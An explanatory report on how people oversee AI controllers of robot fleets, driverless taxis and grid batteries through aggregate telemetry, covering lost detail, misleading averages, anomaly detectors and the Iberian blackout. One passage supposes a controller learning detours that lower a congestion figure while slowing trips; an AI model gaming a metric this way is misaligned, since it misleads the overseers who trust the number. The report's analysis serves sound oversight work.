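# Overseeing AI That Controls Physical Fleets Through Aggregate Telemetry

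## What fleet controllers decide and what people see

AI software now directs warehouse robots, driverless taxis, home batteries and other physical machines in groups too large for anyone to watch each machine. A fleet is a large group of such machines that an operator runs as one system. Its controller is the software that decides what the machines do, and it may run in a data centre, on each machine, or both. The operator's staff, and after them regulators, are answerable for the fleet. They rely on telemetry, the measurements that machines send to their operator while they work, and seldom look at a machine directly. Most of what they see is aggregate telemetry, which combines measurements from many machines or a period of time into a total, an average or a count. Overseeing a fleet this way means judging from these summaries whether the controller is behaving as it should, and intervening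 when it isn't.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a post by Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026. The fleet had 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is roughly 43 cars per agent, but the 3,000 includes cars that were parked or charging, so miles are a better guide. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 an hour, or 340 an hour for each agent on duty. If the cars average 20 miles an hour (a guess), each agent corresponds to about 17 moving cars on average.

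The fleet has grown by half since then. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. A recall in November covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). For comparison, there were about 8,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide after 2025, according to an International Energy Agency figure cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026).

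Use has grown too, but the figures are less precise. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cites a Waymo spokesperson's figure of "over half a million trips each week" from 17 November 2026, and puts driverless miles at about 6 million a week by 24 November, up from 3.9 million in the second quarter. The second-quarter figure is below Waymo's own for February, so the two companies probably count miles differently. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses firmer data, published by California's regulator. It reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, and says the cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles.

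The count of 70 agents dates from February, so nobody outside the company can work out the November ratio from these figures. If staffing had not changed, the ratio would be 64 cars per agent. To keep February's ratio with a fleet of 20,000 cars, Waymo would need about 470 agents on duty at once.

### Driverless taxis

The controller in a Waymo car makes the driving decisions, such as when to brake, which lane to take, and whether a gap is wide enough. It also decides whether to request advice from a human remote assistance agent, and it keeps driving the car throughout. Agents answer specific requests, and the controller can use or reject their answers. They do not continuously monitor a car or a set of cars, so Waymo rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who actively follow a flight from start to finish.

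There is almost no direct human control. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* describes a letter to Senator Ed Markey in which the company wrote that its remote staff do not steer or drive the cars. It said some staff in the United States could prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 miles an hour to get it out of a traffic lane, but that this had never happened outside training.

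An agent sees what one car sends along with one question. The median one-way delay on the link is about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 miles an hour covers a little over three metres in 250 milliseconds, and nearly seven during a round trip. The link is probably a small part of the total delay, because the agent also has to look at an unfamiliar street, understand the question and choose an answer, which takes seconds at best. Remote assistance therefore can't prevent a collision that is one second away, but it suits a car that is waiting or moving slowly because it has met a situation it can't work out.

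Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported in March 2026 that about half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Only an Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing.

The ratio of cars to remote agents would be more informative if people outside the companies knew how often the cars request help. An agent might handle 43 cars comfortably if each requested help once a day, but be overwhelmed if each did so every ten minutes. In February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox asking how they use remote staff. All seven replied, but according to Axios, none disclosed how often its agents step in.

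### Warehouse robots

Amazon runs the largest fleet discussed here. In 2025 it announced its millionth robot and an AI model called DeepFleet. The robots are spread across more than 300 sites. Amazon compares DeepFleet to a traffic management system for a congested city and credits it with improving the fleet's travel time by 10%. The announcement includes no baseline for that figure or explanation of how the company measured it.

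*DEEPFLEET* (Amazon Robotics, 2025), a technical paper from August of that year, gives a more modest account. It describes four neural networks that predict how warehouse robots will move. The warehouse floor is represented as a graph of locations joined by permitted moves. Each robot has a position, a heading, a goal and a load status, and at each step it can move forward, rotate, load or unload, or wait. A central coordinator assigns the tasks. The researchers trained the networks on millions of robot-hours of recorded movement, then tested them on seven days of data from seven floors excluded from training. In the tests, each network had to predict the robots' paths over the next 60 seconds.

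The paper scores the networks in two ways that matter for oversight. One is the average distance in metres between a robot's true path and its predicted path, after the best alignment in time. The other concerns congestion. Take the robots' total travel time, subtract the time they would have needed if they could pass through each other, and divide by the total:

(actual time − free-flow time) / actual time

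This is the share of travel time that robots lose to one another, and the score is the relative error in predicting it.

| Network | Parameters | Path error (metres) | Congestion error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot-centric (each robot's neighbourhood) | 97 million | 8.68 | 3.40% |
| Graph-floor (the floor as a graph) | 13 million | 10.75 | 14.22% |
| Robot-floor (robots plus the whole floor) | 840 million | 16.11 | 9.60% |
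| Image-floor (the floor as a picture) | 900 million | 25.02 | 186.56% |

In the middle two rows, the graph-floor network places robots a third closer to their true paths than the robot-floor network does, yet its congestion figure is further off. The networks differ a lot in size and training data, so this is not a clean comparison of designs. It does show that a fleet-wide number can be nearly right while the network puts individual robots in the wrong places. Observability is the extent to which someone can work out the true state of a system from the available measurements. One congestion ratio for a floor of several hundred robots leaves most of that state undetermined.

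No network routed a robot in any of these tests. The networks were trained to reproduce what robots did under the existing coordination, and cutting travel time would require doing something different. *DEEPFLEET* lists congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling as intended uses, and describes the downstream applications as still in development. The announcement, by contrast, says in the present tense that DeepFleet coordinates robots. Both could be true if Amazon had already built a separate routing tool on top of the predictors, but the paper offers no evidence for the 10% improvement in travel time. As of August 2025, the published evidence is for a forecaster meant to support later planning tools. Software does control the robots directly, and did so long before DeepFleet. Ocado, the British online grocer, also uses central software to direct its robots, which run on a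 grid above stacked storage bins.

Neither Amazon document describes the screens that floor staff use. The announcement says a new site in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering, so people are there to fix machines. The control speeds suggest that none of them reviews routing decisions. The paper describes 20 milliseconds per prediction step as fast enough for control loops that run one to five times a second. A supervisor who takes ten seconds to notice a jam and react is 10 to 50 cycles behind. At that pace, a person can close an aisle, halt a floor or change a rule.

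The researchers use congestion delay as a stand-in for the operational metrics that they want the models to predict "and eventually optimize". If supervisors watch the same metric that the controller optimises, they can learn from a good reading that the optimiser works, but they learn much less about side effects that the metric leaves out.

### The electricity grid

Control rooms for transmission, the high-voltage network that carries power between regions, work quite differently. In North America, certified operators make the decisions there. They see network diagrams, dashboards and alarms, and they have studies of what would happen if a given line or power plant failed. AI mostly serves as another source of advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the grid operator for most of Texas, describes machine-learning tools that give operators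 real-time insights and recommendations so they can decide faster.

The case for such tools rests on how much operators already have to read. A working group of CIGRÉ, an international association of power engineers, studied AI in grid operation from early 2022 to mid-2024 and listed data overload and cognitive load among the problems that AI might ease. In the slides *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki (2025), who directs a power systems centre at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, points out that even ordinary weather can set off many alarms. Severe weather is worse. In the Texas storm of February 2021, demand reached 69 gigawatts, above the 67 considered an extreme winter peak and the 57 considered typical. Kroposki also notes that energy systems have used AI for decades. The slides, from December 2025, show AI and generative AI as the latest in a series of control-room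 tools that began with the slide rule.

Control-room operators can usually act within minutes by calling a power plant, switching a line or, as in Texas in 2021, cutting power to customers. Automatic equipment already handles anything that must happen faster, such as disconnecting a faulted line.

Further down the network, software controls devices directly. A device aggregation, also called a virtual power plant, is a group of small grid devices, such as home batteries, that one company runs and the grid operator treats as one resource. Suppose the grid operator wants five megawatts for an hour and the company has several thousand batteries that can each deliver five kilowatts. At least 1,000 of them must discharge, and the company's software picks which ones, when and at what power. Much of this software is conventional optimisation with no learned model, but that matters less for oversight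 than it might seem, because either way no person reads or approves the commands to individual batteries. The control room sees the group as one resource, in whatever detail the grid's telemetry rules require.

The word "advice" covers two opposite arrangements. Control-room software recommends actions to a person who decides whether to take them, whereas a Waymo car's software makes the decisions itself, with advice from a person. A bad recommendation in the control room takes effect only if the operator accepts it, though the operator may be tired or too trusting. A bad decision by a taxi or a battery controller takes effect at once, and people find out from the telemetry, a request for help, or somebody outside.

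### Intervening and auditing

People can oversee a fleet by intervening or by auditing. Intervening means changing what the machines do while they are operating, such as by responding to a car's request for guidance, closing an aisle or disconnecting a group of batteries. It has to happen before the harm does, so it depends on speed. Auditing means examining decisions afterwards to correct the controller, its rules or the company. An audit can take weeks, but it only works if somebody has kept sufficiently detailed records.

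Waymo's experience in November 2026 shows how much can fall to the slower kind. Its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reported that California's vehicle regulator barred the company from the state's freeways and that Waymo paused freeway rides in every market. The recalls followed. Remote assistance is a weak defence against this kind of error because the software requests help when it detects a difficulty, and it may detect none if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

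The recall also covered every car, because the cars share their software. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or event makes many machines fail together. If one controller drives the whole fleet, you can learn much more about the other cars from one car's misreading of a lane closure than you could if the fleet had 4,488 human drivers. Sharing a controller makes the fleet less safe, because the same error can occur in many cars, but it also makes auditing easier, because an error found in one car is evidence about the rest.

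Between the sensor on a machine and the decision of a person or regulator, oversight runs through seven steps:

1. Summarise. The operator turns readings from single machines into totals, averages and counts, and loses information in doing so.
2. Detect. Anomaly detection is the automatic flagging of data that differ from what was expected. Many detectors work on a residual, the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicted. Their false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that they flag as abnormal.
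3. Ask. A machine that registers a difficulty requests remote assistance.
4. Explain. Staff want to know why the controller did what it did. A faithful explanation states what actually caused the decision; a merely plausible one gives a reason that sounds right.
5. Sample. In a spot check, people closely review a small, chosen set of decisions.
6. Check from outside. Regulators, police, customers and independent instruments supply evidence that did not pass through the operator's own data.
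7. Stop. A machine that cannot continue safely enters a fallback stop, for instance by pulling over. Vehicle standards use the term minimal risk condition. Stopping a whole fleet is a harder problem, since a thousand cars halted in traffic are a hazard of their own.

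## How device data become fleet totals, and what is lost

A sensor in a warehouse robot may measure the wheel motor's current a thousand times a second. Each measurement reaches a supervisor, if at all, as a tiny part of a figure for the whole floor, such as the share of robots in working order. It first passes through a log on the robot, a rule about what to upload, a data store, a formula and a dashboard, and data can be lost at any of these stages.

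The first limit is what the sensors measure, because no later stage can recover what they miss. The robot's computer writes the readings to local memory and typically overwrites the oldest when the memory is full. Designers can also have the robot save a detailed burst of readings around a fault. Investigators depend on these bursts, but owners don't always have them.

The upload rule determines which readings leave the machine. A robot can send its state at fixed intervals or only when something changes. Amazon's *DEEPFLEET* used both kinds of data, with two networks working from regular snapshots and two from event updates. Snapshots miss whatever happens between them. Event updates record when a change happens, but a robot with nothing to report looks the same as one with a broken radio unless robots also send a regular "still here" signal. What a robot sends matters as much as when it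 sends it. *DEEPFLEET* describes a robot by its position, heading, goal and load, which is enough to reconstruct a traffic jam but not to tell whether a worn wheel is slowing the robot.

After storage, a formula combines the data from many robots into a fleet metric, and the dashboard displays the result, often in a colour that changes at a set threshold. An auditor can recover the detail lost in these two stages by looking up individual robots, if the company still has the stored data. The auditor cannot recover data that the company deleted or never uploaded.

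### Why operators discard data

Each robot in Ocado's warehouse at Erith, in south-east London, generates about 5,000 data points a thousand times a second, according to Ingenia's September 2020 article *Hives of activity*. The article equates this with one gigabyte per robot per day, or four terabytes for the whole swarm.

Those figures can't all describe the same data. Five million values a second is 432 billion a day, and a gigabyte can hold only one bit for every 54 of them. Either the robots discard nearly everything before storage, or the article overstates the rate. The true rate may be five thousand values a second, which at two bytes each would come to 0.86 gigabytes a day. Ocado streams operating and sensor data to a data lake, a large cloud store for unprocessed data, where machine-learning software looks for signs of faults. Its engineers can also replay past operation in a digital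 twin, a software copy of the warehouse.

Records of why a robot acted as it did take up a lot of space. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes logging every decision along with the objects the robot detected, the sensor evidence for each, the alternatives and the reason for the choice. Each record takes 2 to 5 kilobytes, so a robot making ten decisions a second produces 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day. Over six months, the retention period Temel takes from the EU's AI Act, 100,000 robots would produce between just over 30 and about 76 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Amazon's million robots would produce ten times as much.

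Thirty petabytes is a weaker reason to delete data than it sounds, because it comes to 300 gigabytes per robot, which would fit on an ordinary laptop's drive. Raw sensor data are a much bigger problem. One high-definition colour camera running at 30 frames a second produces about 16 terabytes a day before compression, thousands of times more than the decision records. Compression reduces that a lot but loses some detail. Even then, a fleet with several cameras per machine can't send all its video over a radio link, and nobody could watch it all.

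Temel proposes storing records in tiers. Every record stays complete for 24 hours. After that, the operator keeps complete records of flagged decisions and summaries of the rest, with compressed data in an archive. Temel projects that compression could shrink the 30 petabytes to between 2 and 5. This is untested at scale. The experiment simulated a warehouse robot making 500 decisions, equivalent to 50 seconds of operation at ten decisions a second.

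The scheme also depends heavily on the flags, because it preserves detail where software has registered something odd. A controller that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may log a routine decision with high confidence, and if a complaint arrives two days later, only a summary is left. An operator could cover part of this gap by also keeping full records of a random sample of unflagged decisions.

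### What a congestion figure leaves out

One example of a fleet metric is the congestion measure in *DEEPFLEET*, which is the share of travel time that robots lose to one another, or (actual time − free-flow time) / actual time. If it rises from 10% to 15% on the same floor with similar orders, the robots are getting in each other's way more, and a supervisor has reason to investigate. Because the measure is a ratio, supervisors can also use it to compare floors of different sizes.

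Suppose 100 robots are under way for an hour and the congestion figure for the floor is 10%, which means they lost 600 robot-minutes between them. Every robot may have lost six minutes, or ten may have been deadlocked for the whole hour while the other 90 lost nothing. The supervisor can leave the floor alone in the first case but should send someone to clear the deadlock in the second, and the figure is the same in both. If the software counts only completed trips, it leaves out the ten deadlocked robots and reports zero congestion.

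Free-flow time is also calculated, since robots can't drive through each other, and it depends on which route the calculation assumes. Suppose a trip takes 100 seconds, including 20 spent waiting for other robots, so congestion is 20%. The controller then sends the robot on a detour through empty aisles, where it drives for 130 seconds and waits for 5. If the software calculates free-flow time along the route the robot took, congestion falls below 4%, although the trip takes 35 seconds longer. A controller trained to reduce congestion could learn to use such detours without anyone intending it, and a supervisor watching only the congestion figure would see an improvement. Tracking trips completed per hour would reveal the slowdown.

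### One number for 2,000 batteries

Amazon and Ocado can look up a single robot when a floor total seems odd. On the power grid, the company running the devices sends a separate grid operator only the telemetry that the operator's rules require. One such operator, PJM, runs the transmission grid and wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Its rules for device aggregations follow from Order 2222, a federal order that opened wholesale markets to such groups.

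Belenky (2026), in *2222*, a set of PJM slides from 1 September, explains that the company running a group sends one value for its power in megawatts, plus a flag for the quality of the data. Groups with batteries that feed the grid also report state of charge, meaning how full the batteries are. Solar sites of 3 megawatts or more report their own power and weather data every five minutes. Where customers are paid to use less electricity, the company reports the reduction rather than the consumption, so the number rests on an estimate of what they would otherwise have used. The required accuracy is ±2% throughout, while the interval depends on the service:

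| What the group sells | How often it reports |
| --- | --- |
| Regulation (continual small corrections to keep supply and demand in balance) | Every 10 seconds |
| Reserves (power on standby) | Every minute |
| Capacity (a commitment to be available) | Every minute |
| Energy only, 10 megawatts or more | Every minute |
| Energy only, under 10 megawatts | No real-time data |

PJM doesn't require data on reactive power. The company may have to produce telemetry for individual devices if PJM audits it or the local distribution company asks.

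A group of 2,000 home batteries, each rated at 5 kilowatts, has a capacity of 10 megawatts. At full output, 40 idle batteries lower the total by 200 kilowatts, or 2%, so PJM couldn't tell from a single reading whether 40 batteries had failed or the metering was slightly off. At half output, the number of failures that could be mistaken for metering error depends on whether the 2% applies to the reading or to the group's capacity, which Belenky doesn't specify. Two percent of the 5-megawatt reading is 100 kilowatts, the output of 40 batteries at half power, while 2% of capacity is 200 kilowatts, the output of 80.

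For balancing a grid the size of PJM's, 200 kilowatts hardly matters. The more serious problem is where the power goes. Suppose half of the batteries are in district A and half in district B:

| What the batteries do | District A | District B | Value PJM receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All discharge at half power | 2.5 MW | 2.5 MW | 5 MW |
| A discharges at full power, B is idle | 5 MW | 0 MW | 5 MW |
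| A discharges at full power; in B, 500 discharge and 500 charge at full power | 5 MW | 0 MW | 5 MW |

If the homes in district A are using 1 megawatt and the line out of the district can carry 3, the line can handle all the batteries running at half power, because 1.5 megawatts leave the district. With A at full power, 4 megawatts leave and overload the line. PJM knows only roughly where the power arrives, because it assigns each group a pricing node, a point on the network for which it calculates a price, and many local lines can lie behind one node. Even separate totals for A and B wouldn't reveal the last arrangement, in which half the batteries in B pointlessly charge the other half.

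State of charge has the same weakness if the company reports it as one average. Suppose each battery holds 10 kilowatt-hours when full and the group's average charge is 50%. If every battery is half full, the group can deliver 10 megawatts for an hour. If half are full and half are empty, it can deliver only 5 megawatts, for two hours, and a control room counting on 10 megawatts in an emergency would be 5 megawatts short.

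The distribution company is responsible for protecting local lines, and it can request device data under the rules. But a line can overload well before anyone requests and reads the data, so records available on request are good for auditing but much less useful for intervening. PJM also would not require real-time telemetry from an energy-only group of 1,999 of these batteries, which would total 9.995 megawatts.

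Omitting reactive power is easier to defend. In an alternating-current network, some power flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing this reactive power lowers the local voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. The inverters that connect batteries to the grid can generally do both, so two groups of batteries with identical megawatts can have quite different effects on voltage. Because the effect is mostly local, whoever manages the voltage needs measurements from the local network, and one reactive total for 2,000 scattered batteries wouldn't help much.

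### Errors that cancel

The best argument for totals is that they are often more accurate than the readings that go into them. Suppose each battery's meter has a typical random error of 20%, independent of the others. With n equal readings, the percentage error of the total is smaller by a factor of √n, which is about 45 for 2,000 batteries. The total's typical error is then 0.45%, well within PJM's 2% limit, even though the individual readings are unreliable. That is accurate enough for balancing the grid, but an auditor who asks for the device data and assumes they are as accurate as the total will be misled.

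Errors with a shared cause don't cancel out in a total. If a software update makes every meter read 3% high, the total is 3% high however many batteries there are. Comparing the batteries with each other won't reveal the error, because they all have it. A fleet that runs the same software on every machine is especially vulnerable to such errors.

Missing devices create a related problem. When 100 of the 2,000 batteries stop reporting, the software has to count them as zero, repeat their last values or assume that they are behaving like the rest. The last option works well if the batteries dropped out at random, but often they haven't. A local power cut can disconnect the batteries from the grid and also switch off the home internet routers that carry their data, so the estimate is worst when something has gone wrong. PJM's quality flag helps a little, because the company can use it to mark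 the value as doubtful.

### Rare events and reversed trends

An average over many machines barely changes when one of them malfunctions. If 1,999 batteries are at 25°C and one is at 85°C, far too hot for a home battery, the average is 25.03°C. The 99th percentile doesn't change, because it leaves out the 20 hottest batteries. The maximum would reveal the hot battery, but false readings from broken sensors can raise it too. If one sensor in a thousand is giving absurd readings at any time, a group of 2,000 has at least one such sensor 86% of the time, and supervisors will learn to ignore the maximum. A list of the batteries above a set temperature would be more useful, with a second sensor on each battery to help identify false readings.

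Averaging over time has the same effect. A battery that switches between charging and discharging at full power every few seconds has an average output near zero over a minute, so it looks idle on the dashboard.

Pooling different groups can even reverse a trend. In this invented example, a taxi company counts how often its cars get stuck in a suburb and downtown:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
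| --- | --- | --- |
| Suburb | 40 in 20,000 trips (2 per 1,000) | 240 in 80,000 trips (3 per 1,000) |
| Downtown | 800 in 80,000 trips (10 per 1,000) | 240 in 20,000 trips (12 per 1,000) |
| Whole fleet | 840 in 100,000 trips (8.4 per 1,000) | 480 in 100,000 trips (4.8 per 1,000) |

The cars did worse in both places, yet the rate for the whole fleet fell by 43% because most trips shifted to the suburb, where cars seldom get stuck. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Driverless fleets are prone to it because companies keep adding cities, road types and hours of service. Cutting service also changes the mix of trips. After Waymo paused its freeway rides, its per-mile figures covered a different kind of driving, though the cars drove no better or worse than before. A controller also changes the mix when it chooses routes or declines trips.

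Separate rates for each district solve the problem in this example, but the downtown rate could hide a similar shift between day and night. Somebody has to guess in advance which differences matter. If the company has kept the trip records, it can correct a bad guess later.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. The case is relevant because large numbers of small devices reacted to a disturbance while the control rooms had almost no data on those devices. AI did not cause the blackout. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the final report of a 49-member Expert Panel in March 2026. ENTSO-E's summary attributes the collapse to many interacting technical factors and does not mention AI.

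The immediate problem was that voltage rose too fast. Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they generated. Shortly after 12:32, the output of large renewable plants fell by about 500 megawatts in 48 seconds, so they absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage. Relays, which automatically protect equipment, then began to disconnect generators from the grid. Each disconnection further reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage for the remaining generators.

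ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's media briefing, puts the first large disconnection, 355 megawatts near Granada, at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 a second later. By 12:33:19, 22 seconds after the first disconnection, the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of the European grid. PJM's one-minute telemetry would produce at most one reading in 22 seconds, and its ten-second telemetry two or three.

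Small generators were the hardest part to reconstruct. In the minute before the Granada disconnection, net load on the distribution networks rose by about 317 megawatts. Net load is consumption minus local generation, so it rises both when people use more and when rooftop solar panels switch off. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes how the panel's first report, in October 2025, left open whether solar, consumption or both caused the rise. This real grid total had two possible explanations, like the 5 megawatts from the batteries.

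The final report partly explained the 317 megawatts. pv magazine reports that distribution operators had no actual production data for generators below 1 megawatt, but that two inverter manufacturers volunteered aggregate data. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, these data showed rooftop systems tripping as the transmission voltage rose, so at least part of the 317 megawatts was solar. The panel also found that higher voltage increased consumption, which would explain another part. The panel's figure for the total loss of small units is still an estimate.

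Readers of the report disagree about how much the small units mattered. Power Magazine calls their role in the loss of generation "massive". DSO Entity (2026), which represents Europe's distribution operators, argues that distributed generation stayed largely connected before the collapse, though it concedes that real-time visibility of small units was limited. Distribution operators have an interest in that conclusion, but the figures tend to support it. Even if all 317 megawatts had been solar, the three large disconnections that followed totalled 2,010 megawatts. But the small units disconnected before the cascade started, when a small loss could have had a larger effect.

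There were also gaps in the data on large plants. Albustami and Taha point out in *The Iberian Blackout* (2025, since updated with the final report's findings) that the overvoltage relays measure voltage inside a plant or behind its transformer. Control rooms generally monitor voltage on the transmission network instead. Just before the Granada disconnection, the transmission voltage there was 417.9 kilovolts, below the upper limits of 420 in Portugal and 435 in Spain, but protection still disconnected the plants. An operator with an accurate, up-to-date reading from the transmission network might still not have known how close the relays were to tripping.

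Albustami and Taha propose software that calculates the voltage at each relay after a possible event, such as the loss of one plant. Where data are missing, it uses upper and lower bounds, and it identifies the plants whose safety it can't determine. In their simulations, which included a model grid of 2,000 nodes, no plant it declared safe tripped within the time the relays need to act. Fleet dashboards could also show "not enough data" as a separate result, because an estimate that fills the gap looks just like a measurement once it is part of a total.

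The investigating panel also lacked some records. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) reproduces two passages on this from the final report. Some owners told the panel that they had no fault recordings, so it could not establish why their generators had disconnected. Many events happened within a very short time, and not all the clocks were synchronised closely enough to put them in order. The transmission operators could not fully observe some parts of the system, so the panel estimated the losses there and warned that its list of disconnections might be incomplete. In its own inquiry, Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's transmission operator, found that emergency disconnection of customers had worked correctly on the transmission network, but it lacked the information to assess what happened inside the distribution networks.

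Better visibility alone would probably not have prevented the blackout. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain-Portugal blackout*, the report found that limited observability "compounded" other factors, including weak voltage control and badly set protection. Spanish operators connected shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 they had about 58% of that capacity connected, and there was no time to add the rest. Albustami and Taha note that the panel concluded manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

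More data would have helped operators before the final minute, while they still had time to act, and after the collapse. De Simón Martín, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of León, lists the lack of information about generators on the distribution networks among the main problems in restoring power.

The panel recommended giving grid operators real-time data on small devices down to the feeder, the local line that serves a neighbourhood. It also wants companies to be able to supply standardised data within 24 hours of a major event, and to investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation. These routine investigations seem the most worthwhile, because they could reveal badly set relays one at a time without new equipment on every roof. But they require plant owners to keep fault records, which some did not. The panel's recommendations are also voluntary.

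## Detecting abnormal behaviour in fleet data

Most anomaly detection software predicts what a measurement should be, subtracts the prediction from the actual measurement, and compares the difference, called the residual, with a threshold. If a home battery should be delivering 4 kilowatts and delivers 3.4, the residual is −0.6 kilowatts, which would trigger an alarm if the threshold were 0.5 kilowatts in either direction.

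The same structure works when there is no single number to predict. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a detector that condenses a robot's recent observations and commands into one score for how far they deviate from normal, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers set the threshold from successful runs. A lower threshold catches more faults but produces more false alarms. Detectors differ mainly in where the prediction comes from.

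### Slow drift

A worn wheel may raise a robot's motor current so gradually that no single reading looks odd. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small residuals until they become noticeable:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + r_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

Here r_t is the latest residual, measured in standard deviations of the normal error. The allowance k is usually half the shift that engineers want to detect, and h is the threshold. Residuals above k raise the sum and residuals below k lower it, but never below zero. If the current runs 1.5 standard deviations too high and k is 0.5, the sum grows by 1 with each reading and passes a threshold of 5 on the sixth. An alarm set at three standard deviations for single readings would not go off for any of the six.

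If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 gives one false alarm per machine about every 930 readings. It detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 readings on average. A single-reading threshold with the same false alarm rate would take about 52 readings.

### Comparison with other machines

The prediction can also come from a machine's peers. If a busy day makes every robot work harder, comparing each robot with the others removes the effect of the workload. A common score is

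(reading − median) / (1.48 × median distance from the median)

where the factor 1.48 makes the denominator match the standard deviation for normally distributed data.

Using the mean and the ordinary standard deviation would be a mistake in small groups, because one faulty machine inflates both. In a group of ten, no reading can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so an alarm set at three would never go off. The median-based score doesn't have this problem. If nine robots draw about 5 amps and the tenth draws 9, and the median distance from the median is 0.1 amps, the tenth scores 27. The machines being compared need to have similar loads, ages and designs.

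### Learned predictors of movement

A simple formula isn't enough to predict where a warehouse robot should be in a minute, because that depends on its goal and on the robots around it. The networks in *DEEPFLEET* make this kind of forecast, though the paper doesn't use them to detect anomalies. Even its best network was off by almost 9 metres on average over 60 seconds, so it isn't unusual for a robot to be a few metres from its forecast position. Shorter forecasts would probably allow tighter thresholds for flagging a robot.

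The best network also depends on the type of fault. The robot-centric network had the smallest position error, but the robot-floor network's error in the timing of loading and unloading was less than half as large (6.53 against 14.91). An operator looking for stuck lifting mechanisms might therefore prefer the robot-floor network.

A team of robots can also go wrong while each robot moves normally, for instance by visiting the right places in the wrong order. *High-Level Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning And Spurious Behavior Detection* (Salanova, Roche et al., 2025) trained a network to recognise such failures in simulated missions. The network classified 91.3% of runs correctly when the fault was inefficient execution, 88.3% when the team violated its core mission, and 66.8% for what the paper calls constraint-based adaptive anomalies. The data were balanced between normal and faulty runs,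 so guessing would score 50%. The network learned from labelled examples of the faults, which operators won't have for a fault they have never seen.

### Checking meters against a model of the grid

Transmission control rooms can base their predictions on physics. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) describes how their state estimator estimates load and generation at every location, fills in for failed meters and provides a starting point for further studies. It can also identify bad measurements. Engineers using it this way take the model of the grid as correct and question the meter, whereas with the other methods they mostly trust the measurement and look for a fault in the machine.

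The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect m readings, more than the n unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid (mainly the size and phase of the voltage at each substation).
2. Find the state x that minimises J = Σ (z_i − h_i(x))² / σ_i². Here z_i is a meter's reading, h_i(x) is what the meter should read if the state is x, and σ_i is the meter's typical error.
3. Compare J with a limit. If the errors are random and of the expected size, J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so the software can look up the value that J would exceed only 1% of the time.
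4. If J is over the limit, remove the reading with the largest residual relative to its expected size, and repeat.

Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines take it out. The meters read 100 megawatts in, and 60 and 30 out, each with a typical error of 2. There are three readings but only two unknowns, because the inflow must equal the combined outflows (ignoring losses). The best fit changes each reading by 3.33 megawatts, so J = 3 × (3.33 / 2)² = 8.3. This is above the limit of 6.6 for one degree of freedom, so at least one meter is probably wrong. The three residuals are the same size, so they can't be used to identify which one.

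Adding a second meter on the incoming line, which reads 91, resolves this. J is now 13.2, above the limit of 9.2, and the reading of 100 has the largest residual. Without that reading, J falls below 0.1.

The test needs more readings than unknowns. It can't check the single megawatt value that PJM receives from a group of batteries, because there is no second reading to compare it with. It also misses errors that are consistent with the grid model.

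### Ocado's robots and track

Ocado's warehouses show how these methods work on a fleet that people can't inspect up close. TechInformed reports that staff aren't allowed to enter the grid where the robots run, because the machines pass within 5 millimetres of each other at a closing speed of 4 metres a second. Ocado's Erith warehouse had 3,000 robots when the article was written. The article is undated, but is probably from 2021 or 2022, because it mentions the delivery company Gorillas as a new rival.

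The detector is meant to find robots that are about to fail. The main protection against collisions is the control system. According to Ingenia, it clears each robot to enter a particular square, and the robot reports when it has left. If a robot breaks down, its square stays marked as occupied and the other robots keep out.

Ocado's engineers used timed motion data from each robot's drive. They adapted WaveNet, a neural network that Google DeepMind developed for speech, because speed over time is a signal much like sound. According to Alex Harvey, Ocado's chief of advanced technology, the network modelled normal speed profiles accurately enough to identify bad moves and distinguish good robots from bad ones.

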